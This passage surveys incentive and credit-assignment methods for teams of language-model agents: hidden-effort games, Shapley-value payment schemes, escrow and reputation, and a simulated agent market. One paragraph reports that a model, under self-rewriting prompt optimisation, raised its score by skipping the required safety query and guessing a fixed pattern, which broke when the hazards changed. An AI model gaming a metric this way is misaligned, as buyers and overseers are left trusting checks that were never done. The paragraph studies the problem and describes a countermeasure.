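Later work has made such contracts quicker to design. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train one neural network to set incentives for a whole class of games, with two to sixteen actions per player, instead of solving each game separately. A second network predicts how the players will respond, and the first learns from those predictions. One of their three test problems is designing contracts for several agents, as in Holmstrom's paper. The method chooses better payments within the rules of a game, but it cannot find a sharing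 rule that the theorem shows to be impossible.

### A test of hidden effort with language models

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmstrom's problem into a text game called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In the basic version, two agents must each choose one of several options with known values. One of each agent's options is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which.

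1. Each agent either answers a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or gives up that reward and pays 0.10 for a query that reveals the other's unsafe option.
2. An agent that made a query can post an anonymous warning on a shared board.
3. Each agent reads the board and chooses an option. The correct choice is the most valuable safe one, which earns 0.15. If both choose correctly, each also gets 0.50.

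The agent that makes a query bears its whole cost, while the other agent gets the information. In the main version, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one, though the agents are not told this. If agents pass on what they learn, and an agent without a warning picks the most valuable option, the payoffs are:

| | Other agent makes a query | Other agent answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
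| Agent makes a query | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

When a query costs 0.10, making one is worthwhile if the other agent also makes one. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents are better off if both make queries, but each would gain by leaving the queries to the other. Above 0.30, they do better answering their own questions.

Malenfant tested fourteen models with publicly available weights and four commercial ones. The table shows some of the results at a cost of 0.10. Information transfer means that the fact reached the agent that needed it.

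| Model | Made a query | Information transfer | Both chose correctly | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 59% | 53% | 27% | 97% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 51% | 22% | 44% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 44% | 20% | 69% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 2% | 0% | 49% |
| OLMo-7B | 77% | 11% | 1% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 9% | 0% | 60% |
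| Mistral NeMo 12B | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Random valid moves | 56% | 6% | 12% | 100% |

Twelve of the eighteen models did worse than random moves, partly because a model that picks the most valuable option without a warning is always wrong. The third percentage requires both transfers to succeed. If each succeeded independently 53% of the time, both would succeed 28% of the time, which is close to OLMo3.1-32B's 27%, so the drop from the second percentage to the third does not mean that agents ignored warnings.

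The weaker models failed for different reasons. OLMo-7B and Gemma-2-2B usually paid for the information but rarely passed it to the other agent. Mistral NeMo mostly failed to produce a valid move. Higher pay would not fix either problem, but training can. Malenfant trained OLMo-7B on scripted examples and then with rewards for correct moves, leaving the game's payoffs unchanged. Information transfer rose from 11% to 62%, and joint success rose from 1% to 39%.

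To isolate incentives, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script, so that a query always led to joint success and answering the question never did. The model's share of the team reward then varied, as did the cost of a query. A query paid off for the model if:

share of the team reward > 0.35 + cost of the query

At a cost of 0.10, a half share is enough, but at 0.20 the model would need 55%. Averaged over nine costs, GPT-5.6 Sol switched between making and not making queries within 0.013 of the predicted share, Nemotron-3 Ultra within 0.024 and Claude Opus 4.8 within 0.030. Sol never made a query when it would lose 0.05 by doing so, and always made one when it would gain 0.05. Sol and Nemotron stopped making queries when these were no longer profitable, as Holmstrom's theory predicts. Opus did so reliably only close to the predicted share.

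Some models often helped even when doing so reduced their own payoff. Fable 5 made a query in 98% of the cases where querying left it worse off, and Opus did so in 46%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In their written explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice first. In *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) thought it reasonable to assume that programmed agents would be "hyper-rational", but these two models were not, at least about their own payoffs.

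Even Sol was less selfish in the full game. It still made the query 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30, well above the point where an agent would score more by leaving the query to the other agent. At 0.40 it did so 4% of the time. Fable was more selfish in the full game. It made queries only 6% of the time at a cost of 0.15, though it almost always made them with the scripted partner. A model's behaviour in one version of the game is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The full-game figures for the commercial models come from only 45 episodes at each cost, and the rewards were points in a prompt, not money.

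Malenfant also used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions to raise its score. Muse Spark's joint success rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to almost zero. The model had learned to skip the most valuable option, which was always unsafe, and choose the next most valuable. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%. A buyer who looked only at the joint result would have paid this team in full and found out about the missing checks only when the hazards changed.

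Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, replays each episode without the query and gives credit only if the query improved the result. It also varies the hidden hazard while keeping everything visible the same, so a fixed guess cannot succeed every time. With instructions trained this way, Muse Spark and Opus always made the query, passed on the warning and chose correctly, even after the pattern changed. The replay needs a simulator that can run the same job twice, and buyers of real work seldom have one.

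## Dividing a joint reward by contribution

Holmstrom's theorem need not apply to a team that can find out what each member did, but the team still has to decide how much of the joint result each member deserves. If an application needs both code and tests, neither the builder nor the tester can claim to have earned any part of the price alone.

### The Shapley value

Much of the work on AI teams now starts from a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If members join a team one at a time, each member's marginal contribution is how much the team's value rises when it joins. This depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the members could join.

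Suppose a job earns $60 after costs and needs a builder and one tester. The team has two testers, A and B, and either could do all the testing.

| Order of joining | Builder adds | Tester A adds | Tester B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, A, B | $0 | $60 | $0 |
| Builder, B, A | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| A, builder, B | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| A, B, builder | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| B, builder, A | $60 | $0 | $0 |
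| B, A, builder | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $40 | $10 | $10 |

The usual formula goes through groups instead of orders. For an agent i in a team of n, it adds up the following over every group S that does not contain i:

[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the value that group S can produce without the others, |S| is the number of agents in it, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the value i adds to S. The builder comes first in a third of the orders and adds nothing. It adds $60 when it comes after only tester A (a sixth of the orders), only tester B (a sixth) or both (a third), so its average contribution is again $40.

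Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, lists four conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole team. (Despite the name, this concerns the budget and not whether the agents do the right work.)
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
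- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a team does two jobs, an agent's share of the combined value is the sum of its shares of each.

Other sets of axioms lead to the same rule. One such set, given in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is linearity, consistency, equal treatment and efficiency.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) proposes Shapley values for teams of language models and gives a negative value to an agent that makes the team perform worse. In a market, that agent's owner would have to pay the team, which is as hard to enforce as the fines in earlier contracts. Symmetry applies to agents, not owners, so an owner can sometimes gain by entering one agent as two.

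### The Escape Room

Hua and colleagues introduce their payment method, Shapley-Coop, with a game for two agents. One must pull a lever, which costs it 1, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. If both pull the lever or both go to the door, nobody escapes and each loses 1. One agent's payoffs are:

| | Other agent pulls the lever | Other agent goes to the door |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the lever | −1 | −1 |
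| Goes to the door | 10 | −1 |

Going to the door is never worse than pulling the lever and may be much better, so two selfish agents both go to the door and stay locked in.

The agent that escapes gets 10 and the agent at the lever gets −1, so together they gain 9. Neither can escape alone, so each is worth 0 without the other. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the two orders in which the agents can join. It adds 0 when it joins first and 9 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 4.5. The agent that escapes should therefore pay the other 5.5, which leaves them with 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 and −1 + 5.5 = 4.5.

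Many other payments would also get them out. Let t be the amount that the escaping agent pays once it is through the door:

agent at the lever: −1 + t if it pulls, −1 if it goes to the door as well

agent at the door: 10 − t if it leaves, −1 if it pulls the lever as well

The first agent prefers to pull if t is above 0, and the second prefers to leave if t is below 11. Any payment between 0 and 11 therefore makes both prefer to cooperate once they have their roles. A payment of 1 would get the door open just as well as 5.5, so the Shapley value matters here only for fairness.

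The payment does not settle who pulls the lever. At a payment of 3, the agent at the door gets 7 and the one at the lever gets 2, so both want the door. At 8, both want the lever. At 5.5, both roles yield 4.5, so neither agent has a preference, but they still have to talk first to make sure they choose different roles. If each picked at random, they would fail half the time and average only 0.5 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.75.

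### How Shapley-Coop sets payments

Shapley-Coop gives that conversation a fixed form with three kinds of message, which Hua and colleagues list in the slides for their NeurIPS 2025 talk. An agent can propose an action, propose a transfer of reward with a reason, or respond to a proposal by agreeing, disagreeing or making a counter-proposal, again with a reason.

The agents decide what to propose by chain-of-thought, which means that the model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. During the task, each agent goes through three steps:

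1. It makes a rough guess at the team's total reward, given the situation and the planned actions.
2. It judges whether its own action helps or harms the others. It gives only a plus or a minus, with no amount.
3. If the action helps, it asks the others for a reward. If the action harms them, it offers compensation.

This is bargaining over externalities, as Coase described it, except that a model's judgement replaces a known amount of damage. In the Escape Room, the agent at the lever marks its action as a plus and asks for part of the 10. The plus doesn't specify how much to ask for, and the two agents could settle on any payment between 0 and 11.

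After the task, the agents know the actual result and calculate more carefully. Each agent adds up the team's reward over the whole task and estimates its marginal contribution by comparing that total with what the team would have earned without that agent. It then works out its Shapley value and uses this to ask for or offer money. The others can object, so the final split is whatever all the agents accept.

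There is a mistake in the formula for the Shapley value, equation 9 in the June 2025 paper. The correct formula uses a different marginal contribution for each group that the agent could join. Equation 9 as printed uses the same one for every group, namely what the agent adds to the complete team. Because the weights add up to 1, averaging a single number leaves it unchanged. In the Escape Room, the two calculations give:

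correct: ½ × 0 + ½ × 9 = 4.5

as printed: ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9

Each agent would therefore claim the entire gain of 9, and the claims would add up to 18. In the example with two testers, the builder would get all $60 and the testers would get nothing.

The conference slides correctly describe the step as an average of marginal contributions across all coalitions (groups of agents), but give no formula. The abstract of the conference version uses the looser phrase "Shapley-inspired reasoning" for how contributions are estimated. The mistake may have had little effect on the experiments, because the agents never ran the formula as code. In one published excerpt, an agent announces that it has analysed the game by Shapley value. It lists how much damage and healing each player was responsible for and proposes percentages, but does not work out what any smaller team would have achieved.

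### Tests in two games

Hua and colleagues tested four set-ups of the Escape Room, all with the model DeepSeek-v3. Agents that could not negotiate consistently failed. Agents that told each other their actions and payoffs sometimes cooperated. Agents given the three steps during the task did cooperate, but the split was often unfair because the first agent to reach an agreement could take most of the gain. With the full procedure, the payoffs came close to each agent's contribution. This is encouraging, but two agents that split everything equally, without considering marginal contribution, would also get 4.5 each.

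The second game, Raid Battle, is harder to divide by instinct. Four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. In each turn, a hero can attack, heal the most injured hero, or taunt the boss so that it attacks the taunting hero instead of the two weakest. An attack earns the hero 2 points and the other two actions earn 0.5. If the boss dies, the team also shares a reward:

team reward = 100 × share of heroes still alive × share of turns left over

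Winning in six turns with everyone alive gives a reward of 100 × 1 × 0.4 = 40. If one hero dies, the reward falls to 30. A taunt that saves a hero's life is therefore worth 10 to the team, but the hero that taunts gives up 1.5 points by not attacking.

Heroes with ordinary negotiation mostly attacked. At the easiest of three difficulty levels, they taunted once in three runs, while heroes with the full procedure taunted 17 times. The damage figures add up to enough to kill the boss in eight of nine runs with the full procedure and in none of the nine with ordinary negotiation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of payment, because the procedure also tells each agent to think about whether its action helps the others, which may make a model taunt more often even without payment.

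Hua and colleagues also compared the agreed split with an expected one. At the easiest level, the first hero, which taunted the most, had an expected share of 29.5%. It received 25.0% under a simpler version, in which the agents had only the steps during the task, and 30.0% under the full procedure. At the middle level, its expected share was 28.3%, and it received 22.0% and 26.3%. The full procedure was usually closer, but at the hardest level the same hero had an expected share of 27.9% and received 28.3% under the simpler version and 26.3% under the full one. In one run at that level, the split moved towards the expected one as the agents negotiated, and after three rounds every hero's share was within about one percentage point of its expected value.

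One can reproduce the expected shares almost exactly from the published tables by adding up the damage a hero dealt, the health it restored and the damage it blocked, dividing by the team's total, and averaging over three runs. A point of healing counts the same as a point of damage, whether or not the healing saved anybody. These shares are not Shapley values, which would depend on what smaller teams could have done. Under Shapley values, if it took all four heroes to beat the boss, each would be due a quarter of the team reward, however much damage it dealt. The experiment therefore shows that the agents could agree on a split close to each hero's share of the activity.

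### Tests on software projects

The third test used ChatDev, a simulated software company in which language models play the chief executive, the programmer and other roles. The agents built two programs, a body mass index (BMI) calculator and a painting application called ArtCanvas, and then negotiated how to split the reward.

Hua and colleagues compared the result with a benchmark from project management called weighted earned value. It counts four kinds of output: code, design decisions, documents and bug fixes. Each kind has a weight, given as a range, and each role gets its share of the output times the weight. In the BMI project, the programmer wrote 45 of 52 units of code and made 3 of 6 bug fixes. At the lowest weights, this gives:

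45/52 × 27% + 3/6 × 15% = 30.9%

| Role | BMI: benchmark | BMI: paid | ArtCanvas: benchmark | ArtCanvas: paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 7.5–17.5% | 15% | 4.3–10.0% | 5% |
| Counsellor | 2.1–6.4% | 3% | 1.3–3.8% | 5% |
| Product chief | 5.4–14.4% | 20% | 5.9–16.3% | 20% |
| Technology chief (CTO) | 5.0–11.7% | 25% | 8.6–20.0% | 10% |
| Programmer | 30.9–47.1% | 25% | 26.4–39.1% | 35% |
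| Reviewer | 11.1–17.9% | 12% | 15.6–25.9% | 25% |

Hua and colleagues are generous in calling this strong alignment, with only minor gaps for most roles. Five of the twelve payments fall outside their benchmark ranges, even though the top of some ranges is more than twice the bottom. In the BMI project, the CTO made two design decisions, wrote no code and got 25%, more than double the top of its range. The programmer also got 25%, well below the bottom of its range.

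Weighted output is not a Shapley value either, so these misses don't prove that the split was unfair by Shapley's standard, and the payments inside the range don't prove that it was fair. The CTO's two decisions added almost nothing if any competent team would have chosen the same tools, but they could be worth far more than 12% if the wrong choice would have made the project fail. Counting decisions can't distinguish these cases.

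In the ArtCanvas negotiation, the programmer agent asked for 40%, arguing that "without me, no app exists". This is the reasoning behind equation 9, which compares the complete team with the team minus one member. Other roles could make the same claim, and the chief executive argued that the project could not have started without its approval. It first asked for 20% and ended up with 5% after the others objected. The method therefore partly measures how well each model argues.

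Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot adjust prices during the work. This hardly matters in a game of ten turns. In a software project, however, a testing agent might discover on the second day that the job is three times as large as everyone thought, and it would have to finish the job before it could argue for a larger share of the reward.

### What would have happened without the agent

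Calculating an agent's Shapley value requires the value of every possible group of agents, including groups that never worked together. A team of n agents has 2^n groups, counting the empty one, so three agents have 8 groups and twenty have more than a million.

A fixed workflow rules out some groups of agents. *HiveMind* (2025) considers seven agents in three layers: three that start the work, three that use their results, and one that writes the final answer. A group with an empty layer produces nothing, so it doesn't have to be run. There are 7 ways to fill the first layer with at least one agent, 7 ways to fill the second and 1 way to fill the third, which leaves 49 groups instead of 128. Storing intermediate results further reduces the number of agent runs. The first three agents each run once, the middle three each run once for each of the 7 possible inputs, and the last runs 49 times,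 for a total of 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 runs.

For larger teams, the usual shortcut is to sample random orders. In Eslami's simulation with eight agents, sampling 3,000 orders gave every agent's value to within 0.005, compared with a team total of 0.224. Evaluating a formula thousands of times takes little compute, but a language-model team has to do the job again for each new group.

*Agents that Matter* (2026) reports the cost of measuring each agent's contribution. On PlanCraft, one of its sets of test tasks, running the full team and then the team without each agent in turn cost $213. Running all the groups needed for a Shapley value cost $705. On BrowseComp-Plus, even leaving out one agent at a time cost $1,857. A buyer couldn't justify spending this much to divide $100, but an owner who uses the same team every day might measure the shares once and reuse them.

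Leaving out one agent at a time takes less computation but can badly underestimate contributions when agents duplicate each other. If the team in the first example loses either tester, the other does the testing and the team still earns $60. Each tester therefore seems to contribute nothing, although the team would earn nothing if it lost both.

Asking a language model to judge how a smaller team would have done is also much cheaper than running that team. On PlanCraft, judged estimates for every group cost $27 instead of $705. *Agents that Matter* cautions that these estimates describe a different game, because the values are a judge's opinions rather than measured results.

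Measuring an agent's contribution requires a definition of "without the agent," no matter how much money the buyer has. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares two definitions. Removal deletes the agent and runs the rest of the team, so it is undefined if the rest of the workflow needs that agent's output. Retention keeps the agent but has it produce a fresh answer, and its contribution is the difference between the answer it originally gave and its average answer. Suppose a tester usually finds five faults and this time finds eight. Removal credits it with all eight, and retention with three. Retention works for every team, but it would be a strange basis for pay, because a tester that always finds eight faults would earn nothing.

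The same work points out that no single number per agent can describe how agents interact. Tester A adds $60 to a team that has only a builder and nothing to a team that already has tester B. A's Shapley value of $10 may be a fair payment for this job, but the builder can't use it to decide whether to hire A for the next job.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid rerunning the team at all. They object that a rerun costs money and changes the conversation: once one agent is missing, the others read different messages and may write different answers, partly by chance. Their method instead traces the final answer back through a single run:

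1. A language model splits the answer into the points that earn credit.
2. For each point, it finds the earlier messages that the point relied on, and then what those relied on.
3. The method lists each set of agents that was sufficient to produce the point, and drops any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.
4. It applies Shapley's rule to the sets that remain.

In one example, agent A supplies background, B finds the key evidence, C rewrites it, D summarises it and E writes the answer directly from B's evidence. B and E are enough to produce the answer, so a longer route through C doesn't count. B and E get half the credit each, and the other three get none.

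On a medical question-answering task with three agents, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than a full Shapley calculation, which matches doing one run instead of seven. Its rankings of the agents agreed well with those from the full calculation (correlation 0.814, where 1 is perfect agreement). Jiang and colleagues prove that the two methods give identical values under certain conditions, including that the order in which the agents work makes no difference. They do not claim that there is one true map of who relied on whom, because the map depends on the language model's judgement.

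They also found agents that contributed little to the answer but did great damage when they failed. A plausible example is a security checker that reads a program and correctly finds nothing wrong. Its work doesn't appear in the final answer, so it earns little credit from a single run, but the buyer would be unwise to do without it.

### A fair share can be a poor incentive

Even paying agents their exact Shapley values would not always motivate them to work. It does if their contributions are separate. In the earlier team where each agent could add $16 of output at a cost of $10, an agent that works is paid $16 and one that shirks is paid nothing, so both work.

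Free riding returns when the agents need each other. If a builder and a tester are both essential to an application, each receives half of its value. The builder will not spend $12 on an improvement that adds $20, because its share of the gain is only $10.

An equal split can also fail when agents' costs differ. Suppose two agents are both essential to a job worth $32, and the work costs one of them $20 and the other $5. The job is worth doing because it leaves a profit of $7, but an equal split pays the first agent only $16, so it refuses. The team should first repay both costs and then divide the remaining $7 equally. The first agent then gets $23.50 and the second gets $8.50, a profit of $3.50 each.

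Now the team has to know the agents' costs, and the agents have a reason to exaggerate them, as they did in the auctions. If the second agent claims that its work costs $9, only $3 seems to be left over. The agent then gets $9 + $1.50 = $10.50, and its real profit rises from $3.50 to $5.50.

In theory, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction, corrects these incentives by paying each agent its entire marginal contribution to the team. The builder would then receive the full $20 for its improvement and would make it. Eslami notes that, under ideal assumptions, the mechanism also makes honest reporting the best policy, but that it generally does not balance the budget. In the Escape Room, for example, the agents would receive 9 each out of a total of 9, so somebody outside the team would have to pay the other 9. Equation 9 produces these same payments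 by mistake.

Shapley shares can also break up a team. The builder and tester A get $40 + $10 = $50 between them, but could earn $60 if they left tester B out. Economists call a split stable, or in the core, if no group of members could earn more by leaving. In this example, the builder can replace either tester that asks for money with the other, so the only stable split gives the builder all $60 and the testers nothing, which seems unfair to the testers.

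A classic theorem guarantees that the Shapley value lies in the core if each agent adds more to a larger team than to a smaller one. Eslami points out that teams of AI agents with overlapping skills tend to have the opposite property, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Some teams have no stable split. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* uses the least core, a split that minimizes the largest shortfall of any group. The method is meant to pay the creators of texts and videos that a language model draws on for an answer, but the same calculation would work for agents.

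### Choosing the team and its connections by price

The trouble with tester B is that the team did not need it. Eslami turns the calculation round and uses marginal contributions to decide which agents to hire in the first place. A group's net value is the quality of its work, minus the costs of delay, risk and duplicated effort, minus a price for activating each member. An agent should join only if:

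value of the team with the agent − value without it > price of activating the agent

If a checking agent costs $4 and would prevent $6 of errors, it should join. A second checker might prevent only another $1 of errors, so it should not join. Eslami's router starts with no agents, repeatedly adds the one that brings the largest gain, and stops when the best remaining agent would cost more than the gain it brings.

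Each channel between two agents also uses tokens, takes time and may carry one agent's mistake to the other. Five agents who can all talk to each other have ten channels, but they need only four if one of them acts as coordinator and every message goes through it. A channel should stay open only if its benefit outweighs these drawbacks. Finding the best team and the best set of channels together is a much larger problem, which Eslami leaves to later work.

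Eslami tested team selection in a simulation with eight invented agents and 500 tasks. The simulation used no language models. Each agent was a list of skill levels, and a formula determined how well a team would do.

| Rule for choosing the team | Agents used on average | Share of the best possible net value |
|---|---|---|
| Use all eight | 8.00 | 38.8% |
| Choose at random | 4.46 | 67.1% |
| Add agents while they are worth their price | 1.96 | 99.5% |
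| Try every group | 1.97 | 100% |

Small teams were bound to do well, as Eslami acknowledges, because the formula gave most agents a single strong skill and subtracted value for each additional member. The router's result fell to as low as 66% of the best possible value when certain pairs of agents were worth more together than separately, and to 79% when its estimates of value contained large random errors.

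The first weakness is serious for the kind of work agents would want to share. In the Escape Room, one agent alone is worth nothing, so the router would compare a gain of 0 with the price of the first agent and hire nobody. The same happens with a builder and a tester if the buyer pays only for a tested application. A router for such jobs has to consider pairs or whole teams, so it again has to compare the large number of groups it was meant to avoid.

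Eslami also suggests predicting each agent's Shapley value before the work starts, from its track record and the type of task, and using the prediction to decide whom to contact and how much to pay agents from different providers. The actual shares would then correct later predictions. Eslami thinks the whole approach needs to be tried on real software and question-answering tasks, with success judged by tests where possible, before anyone claims that it improves real systems.

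## Judging delivered work and settling the bill

Once agents have agreed on a payment, somebody has to decide whether the work deserves it and somebody has to hand over the money. Suppose the contractor in the booking example promises the specialist tester $20 for a test that costs the tester $10 and saves the contractor $30. If the contractor pays first, the tester can keep the money and send an empty report, which saves it $10. If the tester works first, the contractor can use the report, call it worthless and keep the $20. If the two agents expect to deal only once and nobody can enforce the agreement, they will foresee this and not trade, losing a joint surplus of $20.

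Paying part of the price in advance reduces the problem but can't remove it. The tester will do the work only if the money still to come covers the cost of working:

price − payment in advance ≥ cost of the work

$20 − payment in advance ≥ $10

The contractor therefore has to hold back at least $10, and it keeps whatever it holds back if it refuses to pay. However they split the price, either the tester gains by not working or the contractor gains at least $10 by not paying.

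### What each method needs somebody to observe

| Method | How it works | What somebody must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per call | The buyer pays a small sum for each request | That a response arrived |
| Milestones | The buyer pays for each stage of the job | Whether each stage is complete |
| Escrow | A third party holds the price until the agreed conditions for payment are met | Whether the conditions are met |
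| Deposit | A party puts up money that it loses if it breaks the agreement | Who broke the agreement |
| Third-party judge | An outsider rules on the work | The specification and the work itself |
| Reputation | Past conduct affects future business | Who did what in earlier deals, under a lasting identity |

Payment per call protects buyers by keeping each loss small. An agent that pays 1 cent for a price quote and gets nonsense has lost only 1 cent, and it can go elsewhere. This suits services that a buyer can sample, but not building an application, where the first hundred calls are worth nothing unless the rest are completed.

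Milestones also limit how much either side can lose on a larger job. If the contractor pays for the test in five stages of $4, neither side is owed more than one stage's work or payment at a time. But somebody has to judge each stage separately, and a report on the login page is little evidence that the server can handle 500 bookings.

Escrow shows the contractor that the buyer has the money. Ethereum's *ERC-8183* is a standard for escrow on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A blockchain can run programs that hold money. The buyer locks the budget in such a program, the contractor submits the work, and an evaluator accepts or rejects it. Acceptance sends the money to the contractor, minus an optional platform fee, and rejection returns it to the buyer. After the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund.

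The standard allows the buyer to be the evaluator, in which case the contractor knows that the money exists but has no protection against an unfair rejection. The buyer can also get a refund without rejecting the work, by waiting for the expiry date. A contractor that doesn't trust the buyer should ask for an independent evaluator and an expiry date that leaves enough time for a decision. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX, which is helping to develop the standard, describes an addition for partial claims, which would bring the standard close to milestone payments.

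A deposit can make up for a judge who misses some bad work. Suppose the $20 fee is in escrow and the tester adds a deposit. A judge detects an empty report with probability q, and the tester then loses both sums. If the judge never rejects good work, the tester does better to work when:

q × (fee + deposit) ≥ cost of the work

If q is 25%, the deposit must be at least $20, since 0.25 × $40 = $10. If the judge also rejects 10% of good reports, the deposit has to rise to about $47, because only the difference between the two rejection rates rewards honest work:

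(0.25 − 0.10) × ($20 + $46.67) ≈ $10

An honest tester would still profit by about $3.30 on average, but one time in ten it would lose its fee and its deposit through no fault of its own. A small owner might refuse such terms, as it might refuse the fines in the earlier auctions.

Two parties can also use deposits without a judge. Each locks up $40, and the program returns the money only when both approve the same settlement, so an agent that cheats risks its own $40. However, the deposits also allow hold-up. The contractor can offer $5 for a good report, and the tester loses its deposit if it refuses. The tester can make the same kind of threat, so the deposits protect whichever side is more willing to lose its own.

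A judge avoids this stalemate but charges a fee. Paying $15 for a ruling on every $20 test would use up most of the surplus. If the parties call the judge only when they disagree, which happens in one job out of twenty, the average cost falls to 75 cents per job. The loser should pay for the ruling, because otherwise a tester owed $10 would not spend $15 to recover it.

Software can replace the judge's opinion for some questions. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes public registries for agents' identities, reputations and validations, with stronger checks when more is at stake, as in a medical diagnosis compared with a pizza order. Besides client feedback, it lists three technical checks: other parties can rerun the job and put up money behind their answer, a cryptographic proof can confirm the computation, or secure hardware can certify it.

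These checks mainly concern the computation. Even a perfect proof would only show that the agreed model ran, and the model could still have missed a serious fault. Running the job again is more informative, but a language model may give a different answer the second time even if nobody cheated.

### When future trade outweighs the gain from cheating

Reputation needs no judge if cheating costs an agent more in future business than it gains now. Let g be the one-time gain from cheating and v the profit from each honest deal, over and above what the agent could earn elsewhere. Let δ be the weight of the next deal, meaning the chance that it takes place, reduced a little because the money comes later. If cheating ends all future trade, the agent gives up:

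v × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = v × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Honesty pays if g is smaller than this sum, which is the same as:

δ > g ÷ (g + v)

For the $20 test, this gives:

| Who could cheat | Gain from cheating, g | Profit per deal, v | δ must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, if the contractor pays in advance | $10 | $10 | 50% |
| Contractor, if it pays after delivery | $20 | $10 | 67% |
| Contractor, if it pays half in advance | $10 | $10 | 50% |

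The condition assumes that cheating is always detected and that every possible partner hears of it. If the contractor recognises only half of the empty reports, the tester risks only half as much, and δ must be above 67% instead of 50%. If only the victim finds out, the cheater risks losing only future trade with that victim. A shared record therefore deters cheating much more than each buyer's private memory does, if its entries are accurate.

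The condition also depends on profit. If competition pushes the price of the test from $20 to $11, the tester earns $1 per deal but can still save $10 by not working, so δ must be above 91%. The cheapest contractor in a crowded market may therefore have the least future profit to lose. A buyer who can't judge the work well might do better paying a little more for an agent with a valuable record.

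Reputation is a weaker safeguard with short-lived agents because they have no future trade to lose. If an owner starts an agent for one job and then deletes it, the agent's δ is zero, and a bad record matters only if it follows the owner. Even a long-lived agent has no reason to protect its record in a deal it knows will be its last. If both sides know the tenth deal is the last, they expect cheating in it, so honesty in the ninth earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal.

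Owners can also escape a bad reputation by replacing an agent with one under a new name. Suppose a new testing agent has to charge $2 less for each of its first three jobs before buyers trust it. An owner who gains $10 by cheating and then starts again under a new name loses only $6 in discounts. Reputation deters cheating only if a new identity costs more than one act of cheating brings in, whether through a deposit, a long trial period or proof of who the owner is.

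### A test market with 25 agents

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built a market where language-model agents do the work, judge it and decide what to pay. It had 25 agents, five on each of these models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM 4.7 Flash and GPT 5.4 Nano. The five agents on a model had different skills: coding, data science, documents and finance, data querying, and web and media. They traded 234 tasks from three benchmarks. In each round:

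1. Every agent receives tasks from its owner and posts them on the market. It can't do them itself.
2. Other agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a written proposal.
3. The buyer picks a contractor by price, proposal and reputation, or rejects every bid.
4. The contractor chooses a model and a level of reasoning for a temporary worker program, pays for the computing and delivers the result.
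5. The buyer inspects the result without seeing its benchmark score. It must pay half the bid and decides how much of the other half to pay.
6. The buyer collects a reward for the task, and the market records what each side paid or received.

Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest one. Liu and colleagues ran each 24-round experiment with 10 random seeds.

The agents also had to pay for the tokens they spent on bidding, choosing, evaluating and paying. This made small contracts unprofitable. The reward for a contract was:

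reward = number of tasks × 5 × reference cost ÷ success rate

The reference cost is what a standard model, Sonnet 4.6, spends on one task, and the success rate measures how hard the task is. Suppose a task has a reference cost of 10 cents and a success rate of 50%, so its reward is $1. If the decisions around a contract cost $1.50 and doing each task costs 10 cents, a contract for one task loses 60 cents, while a contract for ten gains $7.50. These figures are illustrative; only the formula and the factor of 5 come from the experiment. Liu and colleagues tried contracts for one, five and ten tasks, and used ten throughout because single-task contracts were not viable. Coase described the same obstacle, the cost of making contracts, and even agents that bargain quickly face it when each decision uses tokens.

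Liu and colleagues compared the market with a version in which every agent did its own tasks. The market produced better work, with 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task and 1.55 times as much per dollar of computing. Wealth was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same, close to 1 if one agent has everything) of 0.33 instead of 0.42. One likely reason is that an agent working alone has to do tasks outside its skill, whereas the market can send them to a specialist.

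Surplus per completed task leaves out unfinished tasks. In the market, a task can wait because no agent bids for it or because the buyer rejects all the bids. If agents working alone finished 100 tasks with a surplus of $1 each, the total surplus would be $100. If the market finished only 60 tasks with a surplus of $1.58 each, the total would be about $95. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the market created more value in total.

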